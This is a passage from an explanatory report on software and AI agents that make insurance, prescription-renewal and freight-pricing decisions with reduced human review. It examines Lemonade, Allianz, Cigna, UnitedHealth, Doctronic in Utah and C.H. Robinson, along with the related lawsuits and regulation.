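Many consumers seem to want the same limits as the American banks do. In one survey cited in a later DRCF report, 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order for them. Keen users may be willing to let AI do more. PYMNTS found that 37% of AI "power users" already treated AI as their main tool for managing their finances, but that could include budgeting with read-only access, so the figure doesn't show how many let an agent make payments.

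On 16 November the four regulators set out their expectations of firms in a letter to ministers, published by DRCF (2026). They complain that firms' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026). They also want developers to check later changes to a product against the law. For example, an assistant that first explains household spending may need authorisation from the FCA if it later helps users apply for credit (The Legal 500, *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK*, 2026).

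Muse arrived in Britain in late November. On 24 November the CMA confirmed that Meta had changed its consumer terms after discussions with the regulator. The ICO said Meta had agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027 (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*) and says it will act against organisations that rush to market without building meaningful controls for users.

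## Insurance claims paid or denied by software

The American insurer Lemonade uses a claims bot, AI Jim, to take the first report of a loss in 96% of cases, and it handled about 55% of claims automatically from start to finish at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the securities regulator. AI Jim can also refuse a claim, and an unreviewed refusal can harm a customer more than an unreviewed payment. The best-known disputes over software in insurance, at the health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth, are about refusals.

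### Lemonade's instant claims

To claim for a stolen bicycle, a Lemonade customer describes the theft to a bot called AI Jim in an app, records a video, adds a receipt and enters her bank details. The bot can pay her within seconds. If it lacks the authority to settle the claim or detects a concern, it assigns the claim to an employee based on specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule.

Simple theft and standard pet claims qualify for instant payment most often, while some property damage and liability claims take longer. A Lemonade executive said in March 2025 that the company handled "well over 50%" of pet claims instantly, according to Claims Journal's *Lemonade Embraced AI in Claims From Inception* (2025).

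Lemonade's 55% is a share of claims, and software probably handles a much smaller share of the money. If software settled 55 vet bills of $200 each and employees settled 45 car and home claims of $4,000 each, software would handle 55% of the claims but only 6% of the money. Lemonade also defines "automated" less precisely than the lending company Upstart does, and doesn't report how many of the automated claims were paid and how many were denied.

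Lemonade's later statements to investors suggest that it still relies on software. In November 2026 its chief executive, Daniel Schreiber, said the company had 1,321 employees, fewer than four years earlier, although its premiums had nearly tripled, according to Benzinga's *Lemonade Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Those employees also sell policies and write software, so the figure doesn't show how the automated share of claims has changed. On the same call, Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, said the company would open its systems to customers' personal agents. If this includes claims, a customer's agent could file one and AI Jim could pay it before anyone at Lemonade looked at it.

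Lemonade's chatbot, AI Jim, may reject a claim "based on rules", but artificial intelligence may not make that decision, according to a company statement quoted by Mind Matters (2021). In May 2021, after an outcry over a tweet about "non-verbal cues" in customers' videos, Lemonade (2021) promised that it would never "let AI auto-reject claims". The distinction reconciles that promise with the company's latest annual report, which states that AI Jim often pays or declines claims within seconds.

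The promise therefore restricts the technology but doesn't guarantee human review. Fixed rules are more predictable than a language model, but they depend on correct inputs. For example, a customer insured since 1 May might report that a theft happened on 03/06, meaning 3 June. If the software reads the date as 6 March, it will refuse a valid claim even though the rule it applies is sound.

### Why paying and refusing differ

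An insurer bears the cost of its mistaken payments, so it has good reason to limit them. Suppose checking a claim costs $30 in staff time, the average claim is $200 and 5% of claims should not be paid. Paying every claim unchecked would lose the insurer an average of $10 per claim (0.05 × $200), less than the cost of checking. If the loss per claim rose above $30, the insurer would notice it in its accounts and could start checking again.

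Mistaken refusals save the insurer money, at least at first. If its software refuses 100 valid claims of $200 each, the insurer keeps $20,000 that it owes. If ten of those customers appeal and win, it pays them $2,000 and keeps $18,000. Regulators, lawsuits and departing customers can make such errors expensive, but only if someone discovers them. A refused customer may not know what her policy covers, or may decide that $200 isn't worth the effort of an appeal.

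The effects of a refusal can also be harder to reverse in health insurance. An insurer that refuses a claim for a stolen bicycle can pay later with interest. But if a health insurer refuses in advance to cover a treatment, the patient may go without it, and winning an appeal months later won't restore the lost time.

Automatic payment can also harm honest customers, because fraudsters can submit small claims until they learn which ones pass, and honest customers then pay for the fraud through their premiums. Some refusals are so simple that a human reviewer would add little, such as denying a claim for a theft that happened a year after the policy ended. A quick answer also lets the customer appeal sooner.

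Software can also pay part of a claim and deny the rest. If a customer claims $250 for a vet's bill and the software approves $170, the insurer will record a payment, although the software has refused $80. An insurer that promises human review of every rejection should therefore say whether this includes partial payments.

### Project Nemo, agent by agent

The German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to process claims for food that spoils during power cuts. These claims are small, with a threshold of A$500, but thousands can arrive after one storm. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of Laura, a customer in Adelaide who loses A$250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut and files a claim online, which seven AI agents then work on.

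| Agent | Task in Laura's claim |
|---|---|
| Planner | Starts the workflow and later receives the proposed payout |
| Cyber | Oversees data security |
| Coverage | Checks that her policy covers food spoiled in severe weather |
| Weather | Confirms that a weather event matches her claim |
| Fraud | Looks for signs of fraud |
| Payout | Works out how much to pay |
| Audit | Reviews the process and summarises the agents' decisions for an employee |

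The employee then makes the payment decision. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," said Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer of Allianz Services, in November 2025. Nemo therefore provides decision support, although Allianz describes it as automating claims.

Allianz reports that Nemo cut processing and settlement time by 80%. The agents prepare Laura's claim for the employee in less than five minutes, but settlement still takes hours or up to a day. Most of that time must pass after the agents finish, while the claim waits for an employee or the payment goes through. Allianz therefore has a reason to remove the human step if it wants to cut the time much further. The audit agent's summary, like the summary of a bank client's file, could hide an earlier error, such as matching Laura's address to the wrong storm.

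Allianz's descriptions in 2026 don't make clear whether an employee still approves every payment. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March, says that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers but doesn't say who approves payments. It also uses "human-in-the-loop" for people who monitor the AI and can intervene. That is closer to "on the loop" oversight, which would allow payments that no one has reviewed.

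This wording is not enough to show a change. Allianz may only have shortened its description, and it also mentions training employees to challenge the AI's recommendations, which suggests that people still decide at least some claims. Insurance News, a trade publication, also describes a pilot in which a human makes the final payout decision.

Allianz's statements about speed also vary. In March it reported that processing time had fallen from around seven days to less than one, a cut of more than 85%. A month later, Allianz Australia (2026) described a tool "piloted in Australia" that "has the potential" to reduce processing time. This is weaker language than one would expect for a result already achieved at scale.

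In 2025, Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically. Software extracts the text from a vet's invoice, and AI models check details such as the date and policy number against the customer's policy. The system sends uncertain cases to an employee. It follows a fixed sequence, so it is closer to an automated decision model than an agent. Allianz gives this simpler system more freedom than its agents for spoiled food claims, which at launch needed an employee to approve every payment they proposed.

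### Cigna's batches of refusals

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal Cigna records about a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna's software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which the company covers the test or treatment. If so, the software can approve the claim. Otherwise, the claim joins a batch of refusals for a Cigna doctor to sign.

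According to the two outlets, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in about ten seconds. One patient received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test after such a denial, and Cigna had to pay only because he took his appeal all the way to an outside reviewer.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures, uses no artificial intelligence and doesn't deny anyone care, because it applies after treatment. Refusing a claim after treatment is less dangerous than refusing it in advance, but the patient may still have to pay the bill. In *Cigna's Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2025), the company also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims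 broke ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. PxDx does follow an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, since it applies a fixed list to each claim, but it is an automated decision model rather than an AI agent.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They allege that it denied hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that state law requires, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that doctors used the PxDx software to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

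Judge Dale Drozd narrowed the case in March 2025. He dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for benefits under ERISA, some because the patients had sued too late. He also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six named plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had refused their treatment. Patients may find it hard to know which process produced a refusal, since the evidence is in the insurer's records.

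Another named plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), but the claims of the other two and of the proposed class remain. By 24 August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties had agreed that its witnesses would testify only once for this lawsuit and a similar one in Connecticut, according to another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of that date. The central allegation, that doctors signed without reviewing, had not yet been proved.

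### How many cases fit into an hour

A reviewer's speed can show whether a review was possible. Dividing 3,600 by the seconds spent on each case gives the number of cases reviewed per hour. The table shows this calculation for 300,000 refusals.

| Time per case | Cases an hour | Working time for 300,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds (50 in ten seconds) | 18,000 | 17 hours |
| 1.2 seconds | 3,000 | 100 hours |
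| 30 seconds | 120 | 2,500 hours |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 25,000 hours |

The reported saving in doctors' time is possible only because nobody read most of the files. At 1.2 seconds each, one doctor working 40 hours a week could sign all 300,000 refusals in two and a half weeks, while spending five minutes on each would take about 78 doctors two months.

If the reporting is accurate, most of these refusals took effect without meaningful human review, even though Cigna's records contain a doctor's signature for each. The 1.2 seconds is an average, so a doctor might have spent ten minutes on one unusual claim and signed 499 others together. Cigna could argue that a doctor adds little when the only question is whether two codes match, and that the patient's own doctor can correct a wrong code and resubmit the claim. That may be a fair defence of automatic refusal, but it isn't evidence that doctors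 reviewed the claims.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Reviewers may have enough time but too little freedom to disagree with the software. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth. The program forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million earlier patients. The two patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are publicly funded plans that private insurers run for older and disabled Americans.

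The families allege that UnitedHealth used these forecasts to end payment for nursing care that patients' own doctors considered necessary. According to the lawsuit, the company told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast and disciplined those who deviated. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, even an employee who read the whole file would have had almost no room to depart from the forecast. A target for the average across many patients would have left more discretion.

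UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. The company said the forecast helps staff tell families and carers what support a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

In February 2025 John Tunheim, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed most of the families' claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims that UnitedHealth breached its contract and its duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court can examine whether the company kept that promise. Tunheim did not decide whether the allegations were true.

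The families allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, an often-quoted figure. They base it on the share of appealed refusals that UnitedHealth or a judge reversed, and they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 90% is probably too high for refusals in general.

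The health research organisation KFF found that Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 82% of the refusals they reconsidered. These figures cover all insurers and many kinds of care, whether or not software was used in the decision. They make it likely that some wrongly refused patients never appeal, but don't show how many.

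NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* cites a US Senate committee's finding that AI-based claims software contributed to a surge in refusals to cover care after a hospital stay. Senate investigators found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Other policies may have changed in those years, so the increase alone doesn't show how much the software contributed.

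### Which of these systems are agents

Most of the systems in these cases are automated decision models. Only Nemo's owner, Allianz, calls its software an AI agent system, and it hasn't published enough about the seven agents to show how freely they choose their steps.

| System | Type | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Lemonade's AI Jim | Chatbot that refuses claims under fixed rules, according to the company in 2021 | None for about 55% of claims |
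| Allianz's German pet claims | Automated decision model | None for 49.7% of claims in 2025 |
| Allianz's Project Nemo | AI agents | An employee made every payout decision at launch |
| Cigna's PxDx | Automated decision model | Doctors sign refusals, allegedly without reading the files |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Automated model that forecasts the length of care | Staff decide, according to UnitedHealth, but allegedly had to follow the forecast |

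The disputes over Cigna and UnitedHealth are therefore poor evidence that agents deny medical care. They are more useful as a warning about human approval, because reviewers could approve an agent's proposed refusals in the same hurry or under the same strict targets. People may also defer to software even when they have enough time and freedom to disagree.

### Rules that require a person to refuse

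California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law also prohibits insurers from basing such decisions solely on data about groups of patients.

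SB 1120 deliberately treats approvals and denials differently, leaving insurers free to approve care automatically. It requires that the individual patient be considered, which would be hard to do in 1.2 seconds, but it sets no minimum time for a review. The law also doesn't cover everyone in California, because federal law generally governs Medicare Advantage and plans that large employers fund themselves. SB 1120 would therefore not have settled the dispute over nH Predict.

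The law's effect is hard to measure. An insurer's refusal rate could stay the same even if its doctors began reading files properly, or fall because the insurer changed its list of covered treatments. Regulators would need to know how long doctors spent on each refusal and how often they overruled the software. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, more directly addresses the risk that doctors defer to the software. It requires the medical director to use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

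CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, told Medicare Advantage insurers in February 2024 that they may use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions but must consider each patient's circumstances. Insurers may not end payment for care after a hospital stay based on a predicted length of stay alone. Plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that the company did this.

CMS has since brought similar software into traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Its WISeR programme began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to help check requests for certain treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. If a doctor doesn't ask for approval in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays.

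Under WISeR, software may support the approval of a request, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. That clinician works for a company that earns a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a treatment. CMS adjusts the companies' payments for quality and can audit their decisions, which reduces but doesn't remove the incentive to refuse too many requests.

The programme is in its first year, so it is too early to tell whether patients are better or worse off. Refusal rates and waiting times can't show whether the clinicians exercise real judgment. A better test would be to give a sample of refused requests to independent doctors who haven't seen the software's recommendation, and count how often they would have approved the treatment.

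## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Utah has set written terms for when doctors may stop checking an AI system's prescription renewals in advance. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a New York health technology company, would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. At first, doctors would review every renewal before it took effect, then only afterwards, and finally they would review only a sample.

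In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal the software recommended, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Some early reports had described the last stage as if it had already begun. Straight Arrow News, in *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, wrote that Utah let AI renew certain prescriptions "without human oversight".

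Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Since 2024, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to suspend enforcement of such rules for an individual company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025 for a 12-month term.

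### From the request to the pharmacy

Suppose a man is running out of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. He opens a Doctronic account, proves his identity through an outside verification service and photographs his pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the label and checks that the name matches his. It then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the software refers him to a doctor licensed in Utah.

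Next, the software asks why he takes the drug, whether it works and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about his other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It compares his answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose.

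In the first phase, a doctor reviews the software's recommendation before the pharmacy receives it. In later phases, the software sends it directly to the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and raise doubts with a Doctronic doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. According to Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic charged four dollars per renewal at launch, and patients whom the software didn't clear could have a free video visit with a doctor.

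Doctronic's system is closer to an AI agent than most of the insurers' claims software is, because it questions the patient, consults outside records and can send the renewal order itself. However, the agreement fixes the sequence of the main steps.

Even in the first phase, a doctor may never hear about a patient whom the software turns away because it can't read the bottle's label or match the name on it. The patient sees a message that the software can't help, with an email address for technical support. This could happen to a woman whose bottle still has her maiden name on it, and no clinician would know she was about to run out of medicine.

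### Which drugs the software may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs, ranging from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The exclusion of drugs that need monitoring is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. The original list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. For the blood thinners, the office proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file before releasing later refills. For chlorthalidone, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

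According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills that can cause dependence.

### How human review recedes

| Phase | Patients, in the original agreement | Doctors' review | Can the patient get the drug before a doctor sees the case? |
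|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | No |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Yes |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Yes |

The main change comes at the start of phase 2, when doctors still read every case but only after the renewal has taken effect. The software therefore makes the decision without prior human review. A doctor who spots a dangerous drug interaction can still phone the patient, but the patient may already have taken several doses.

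The state later tightened the threshold for leaving phase 1. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions, where 250 across all groups used to be enough, and the office must still approve the move. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the original list, doctors will have reviewed at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance by the time the last group leaves phase 1. The change also means that a large number of requests for allergy tablets can no longer end advance review for blood thinners.

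The agreement is more precise about the number of cases than about the quality required. It requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the software, but doesn't set a minimum acceptable rate. According to the office's FAQ, a tool in its clinical pilots ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring. No such figure has been published for Doctronic, so outsiders can't tell in advance which results would keep doctors in their current role.

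### Reports to the state and liability

Every month Doctronic must report how many requests the software accepted and denied, how many of each kind a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctors agreed with the software. It must also pass on complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of. The office says it checks the key figures itself. But a patient who suffers a bleed and goes to the nearest hospital may never tell Doctronic, so the count of reported harm is probably too low.

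The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic and requires the company to protect the state from claims. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, whom the office's FAQ describes as an "accountable practitioner". That accountability is limited because the state agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only role is to be listed as the prescriber on AI renewals and who has no direct contact with patients.

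Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at 200 dollars or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now says in its FAQ that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

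### What a test of 500 cases can miss

Doctronic supported its application with a study that compared its software's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. The company also reported that its software produced no "clinical hallucinations" (invented medical content). Expert reviewers examined cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the software's performance better in 36.1% of them.

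Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent. It also tested urgent care, which mostly involves diagnosing people who have just fallen ill, whereas a renewal depends on whether a drug taken for years still suits the patient. A system that diagnoses new illnesses well could still miss that a patient's kidneys are slowly failing.

Even a perfect score would leave room for serious errors. If each case has a probability p of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

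(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 500 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%.

| Cases with no serious error | Upper 95% bound | Errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (original phase 1, or one medicine group now) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
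| 500 (the company's study) | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 (original phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The true rate may be far below these upper limits, but the limits assume that the reviewers catch every serious error and that future patients resemble those in the test. If one of the four mismatched treatment plans in Doctronic's study was a serious error, the upper limit rises from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

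A threshold of 250 renewals is therefore a weak test for rare harm. Software that makes a serious error in one of every 500 renewals, on average, has about a 61% chance of completing 250 without one. Spot checks in phase 3 can also miss serious errors. If ten occur in a month, a random 5% sample has about a 60% chance of missing all of them, and a 10% sample has about a 35% chance.

### The first five months

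The state's first results cover five months of the pilot and are more relevant than the company's study because they come from actual renewals. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious.

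Out of 1,000 requests, these rates would give 720 recommended renewals, of which doctors would question about 65. In phase 1 a doctor can hold those 65 until the missing result arrives, but in phase 2 they would go to the pharmacy first. About 87 other patients would see a doctor unnecessarily, which takes up time but is much less dangerous. The state called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

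The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another. When a reviewer and the software disagree, the software isn't necessarily wrong. The presentation describes the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although the state has started an independent review. The physicians judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new medicine, the doctor could agree with the renewal because the file looked complete. Outside doctors could find such gaps by interviewing some of the same patients.

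### Objections and the state's replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only after it started. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

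The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. This was a good answer about the pilot's safety at that moment, but a weaker one to the board's objection. The board was concerned about renewals that no doctor assesses, which the agreement was designed to lead to. The members present at a May meeting voted unanimously to ratify the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

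Other critics focus on what the software can't observe. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that the software can't measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, but a pharmacist can. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that a patient may mention a headache or rash at a renewal, and a clinician must then judge whether the drug caused it.

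Full medical records would help with some of this, since Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected but not the patient's kidney function or whether a hospital stopped one of the drugs. Still, the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment. A strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate the office cites. Missed medication also harms people, and busy clinics often approve refills from a queue with little individual review.

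This defence is fair if the patient would otherwise get no medicine or a hurriedly signed renewal. The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because changes in a patient's records matter most in long-term treatment. Oskowitz went much further than the evidence allows when he called the software "infinitely safer than a human doctor" (quoted in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, Becker's Hospital Review).

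An outside security team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch. The office replied that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops blocked controlled substances. Those stops limit what an addicted or criminal user could obtain, but they do less for an ordinary patient who hides a recent bleed to avoid a doctor's visit. That patient could also hide it from a doctor online.

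### Changes and imitators by late 2026

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Origo's account suggests that it had not done so by October. Despite the board's objections, the state never suspended the pilot. On its status page, the state reported no serious safety incidents in the first three months, but doctors approved every renewal in that period, so this record is little evidence of how safe the software would be without them. The pilot's original 12 months ended in October 2026, and any continuation requires a new decision, according to the office's FAQ.

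Utah has approved similar pilots. Legion Health and August AI are allowed to renew existing prescriptions. August AI will also start with review before renewal and later switch to review afterwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In another pilot, Expect Fitness uses AI to plan pelvic-floor physiotherapy.

A fourth company, Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals. Since 5 October, its app has been able to choose a first prescription for acne from eight creams and gels after analysing a scan of the patient's face. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them, and those for the next 400 in weekly reviews after they are sent. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each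 month. A hundred cases without a serious error would leave an upper bound of 3% on the rate of such errors, which is easier to accept for a cream that may cause redness than for a blood thinner. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

There is less evidence that other states are copying Utah. Becker's reported in January that Doctronic's founders were in talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, but the talks don't show that any of these states has let AI renew prescriptions. The law firm Hooper Lundy says disputes like the one between Utah's AI office and its medical board could arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which have similar programmes for testing new technology.

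## Freight quotes and supplier negotiations

Companies can let software price a shipment or agree terms with a supplier without the kind of state permission Doctronic needed before its software could renew prescriptions in Utah. Some have stopped reviewing these decisions in advance. The best-documented examples are the American freight broker C.H. Robinson and the retailer Walmart, which uses software from Pactum to negotiate with some suppliers.

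### From an email to a truck

C.H. Robinson buys transport from trucking firms, shipping lines and airlines, resells it to companies with goods to move, and keeps the difference in price. In 2025 it managed about 37 million shipments and $23 billion in freight, or about $620 per shipment, according to its annual report. Some customers pay rates agreed in advance, mostly for a year or less. Others ask for a price for a single shipment, and an AI agent answers the requests that arrive by email.

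When a customer emails to ask the price of moving, say, 18 pallets from Atlanta to Dallas on Thursday, C.H. Robinson's AI agent reads the places, date and weight from the email and sends them to a separate program, the Dynamic Pricing Engine. That program calculates a price from current market data, and the agent emails it to the customer, according to the company's chief technology officer in FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*. The price therefore comes from something close to an automated decision model, and the agent mainly interprets requests, which customers can write in any form.

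If the furniture maker accepts, it emails an order. A second agent extracts the details, decides whether the goods should have their own truck or share one with other customers' freight, and enters the order in C.H. Robinson's system. A third requests a pickup time. Once C.H. Robinson accepts an order at a fixed price, it may have to pay a carrier more than the customer pays.

Employees do most of their work before and after these steps. Slides from May (C.H. Robinson, 2026) show the account team setting a pricing strategy in advance, configuring the software that creates orders, and giving feedback on quotes afterwards. The company labels this feedback "Human in the Loop", but it is closer to an audit, because nobody in the sequence approves a quote before the customer receives it.

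### Tasks and decisions about money

C.H. Robinson's headline figures count tasks, many of which involve little money. In October 2024 the company published daily volumes for three kinds of email requests.

| Task | Number a day | Response time | What a mistake might cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting a price | 2,600 | 32 seconds | A load carried at a loss, or a lost sale |
| Creating an order | 5,500 | 90 seconds | A truck of the wrong size or on the wrong day |
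| Arranging an appointment | 3,000 | 60 seconds | A missed slot at a warehouse |

Quotes made up 23% of these 11,100 tasks. Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle* reports that by 2025 the company's agents had performed more than 3 million tasks, including over a million price quotes and about a million orders. Price quotes were therefore about a third of the total.

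Other agents mostly handle routine tasks. When a carrier fails to collect a small shipment, one agent phones to ask what happened and another decides what to do next. C.H. Robinson says it has automated 95% of these checks, saving over 350 hours of work a day. A wrong decision might send a truck on a wasted trip. The company's slides show staff handling the exceptions.

The quoting agent covers only a small part of C.H. Robinson's business. The company's North American trucking division receives about 600,000 quote requests a year, chief financial officer Damon Lee said in FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*. Even if every request led to a shipment, that would be less than 2% of the company's 37 million shipments. Employees used to take 17 to 20 minutes per quote and answered only 60% to 65% of requests, but the company now answers all of them. At least 210,000 requests a year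 would therefore have received no answer or a late one, so the agent isn't replacing a human decision in those cases.

In June 2026 the chief executive, Dave Bozeman, went further, saying that an AI agent responds to 100% of quote requests, according to Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026). Lee had said only that the company could respond to all of them with an agent at the centre of the process, which leaves open the possibility that employees price the difficult ones. Neither statement gives the share of shipments that went from email to delivery without employee involvement.

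Staff still do more of the work in international freight than in trucking. In October 2026 C.H. Robinson reported that agents had delivered over 80,000 quotes for ocean and air cargo, in two to three minutes instead of one to three days. These agents make more choices than the trucking agent, such as identifying which of Shanghai's two ports a customer means and suggesting a route inland. But the company said it had more work to do on automating bookings, and its customs brokers still handle validation and compliance.

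### A pricing strategy that changes during the day

An error in one quote costs little. If the software estimates that a truck will cost $1,600 and quotes the customer $1,850, but the truck costs $1,950, C.H. Robinson loses $100. But customers compare brokers, so if the software quotes $150 too low as often as $150 too high, they will accept more of the low quotes, and the errors won't cancel out.

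Lee described another agent that manages the pricing strategy. Staff might set the strategy at 8 a.m. on Monday, and by 8:05 the agent is testing whether it brings in the expected volume and profit. If it doesn't, the agent changes the strategy two minutes later, and it may do so hundreds of times a day. If the agent cut the target margin from 15% to 12% of the price, the quote for a truck that costs $1,600 would fall from $1,882 to $1,818, and every other quote would fall similarly until the next change.

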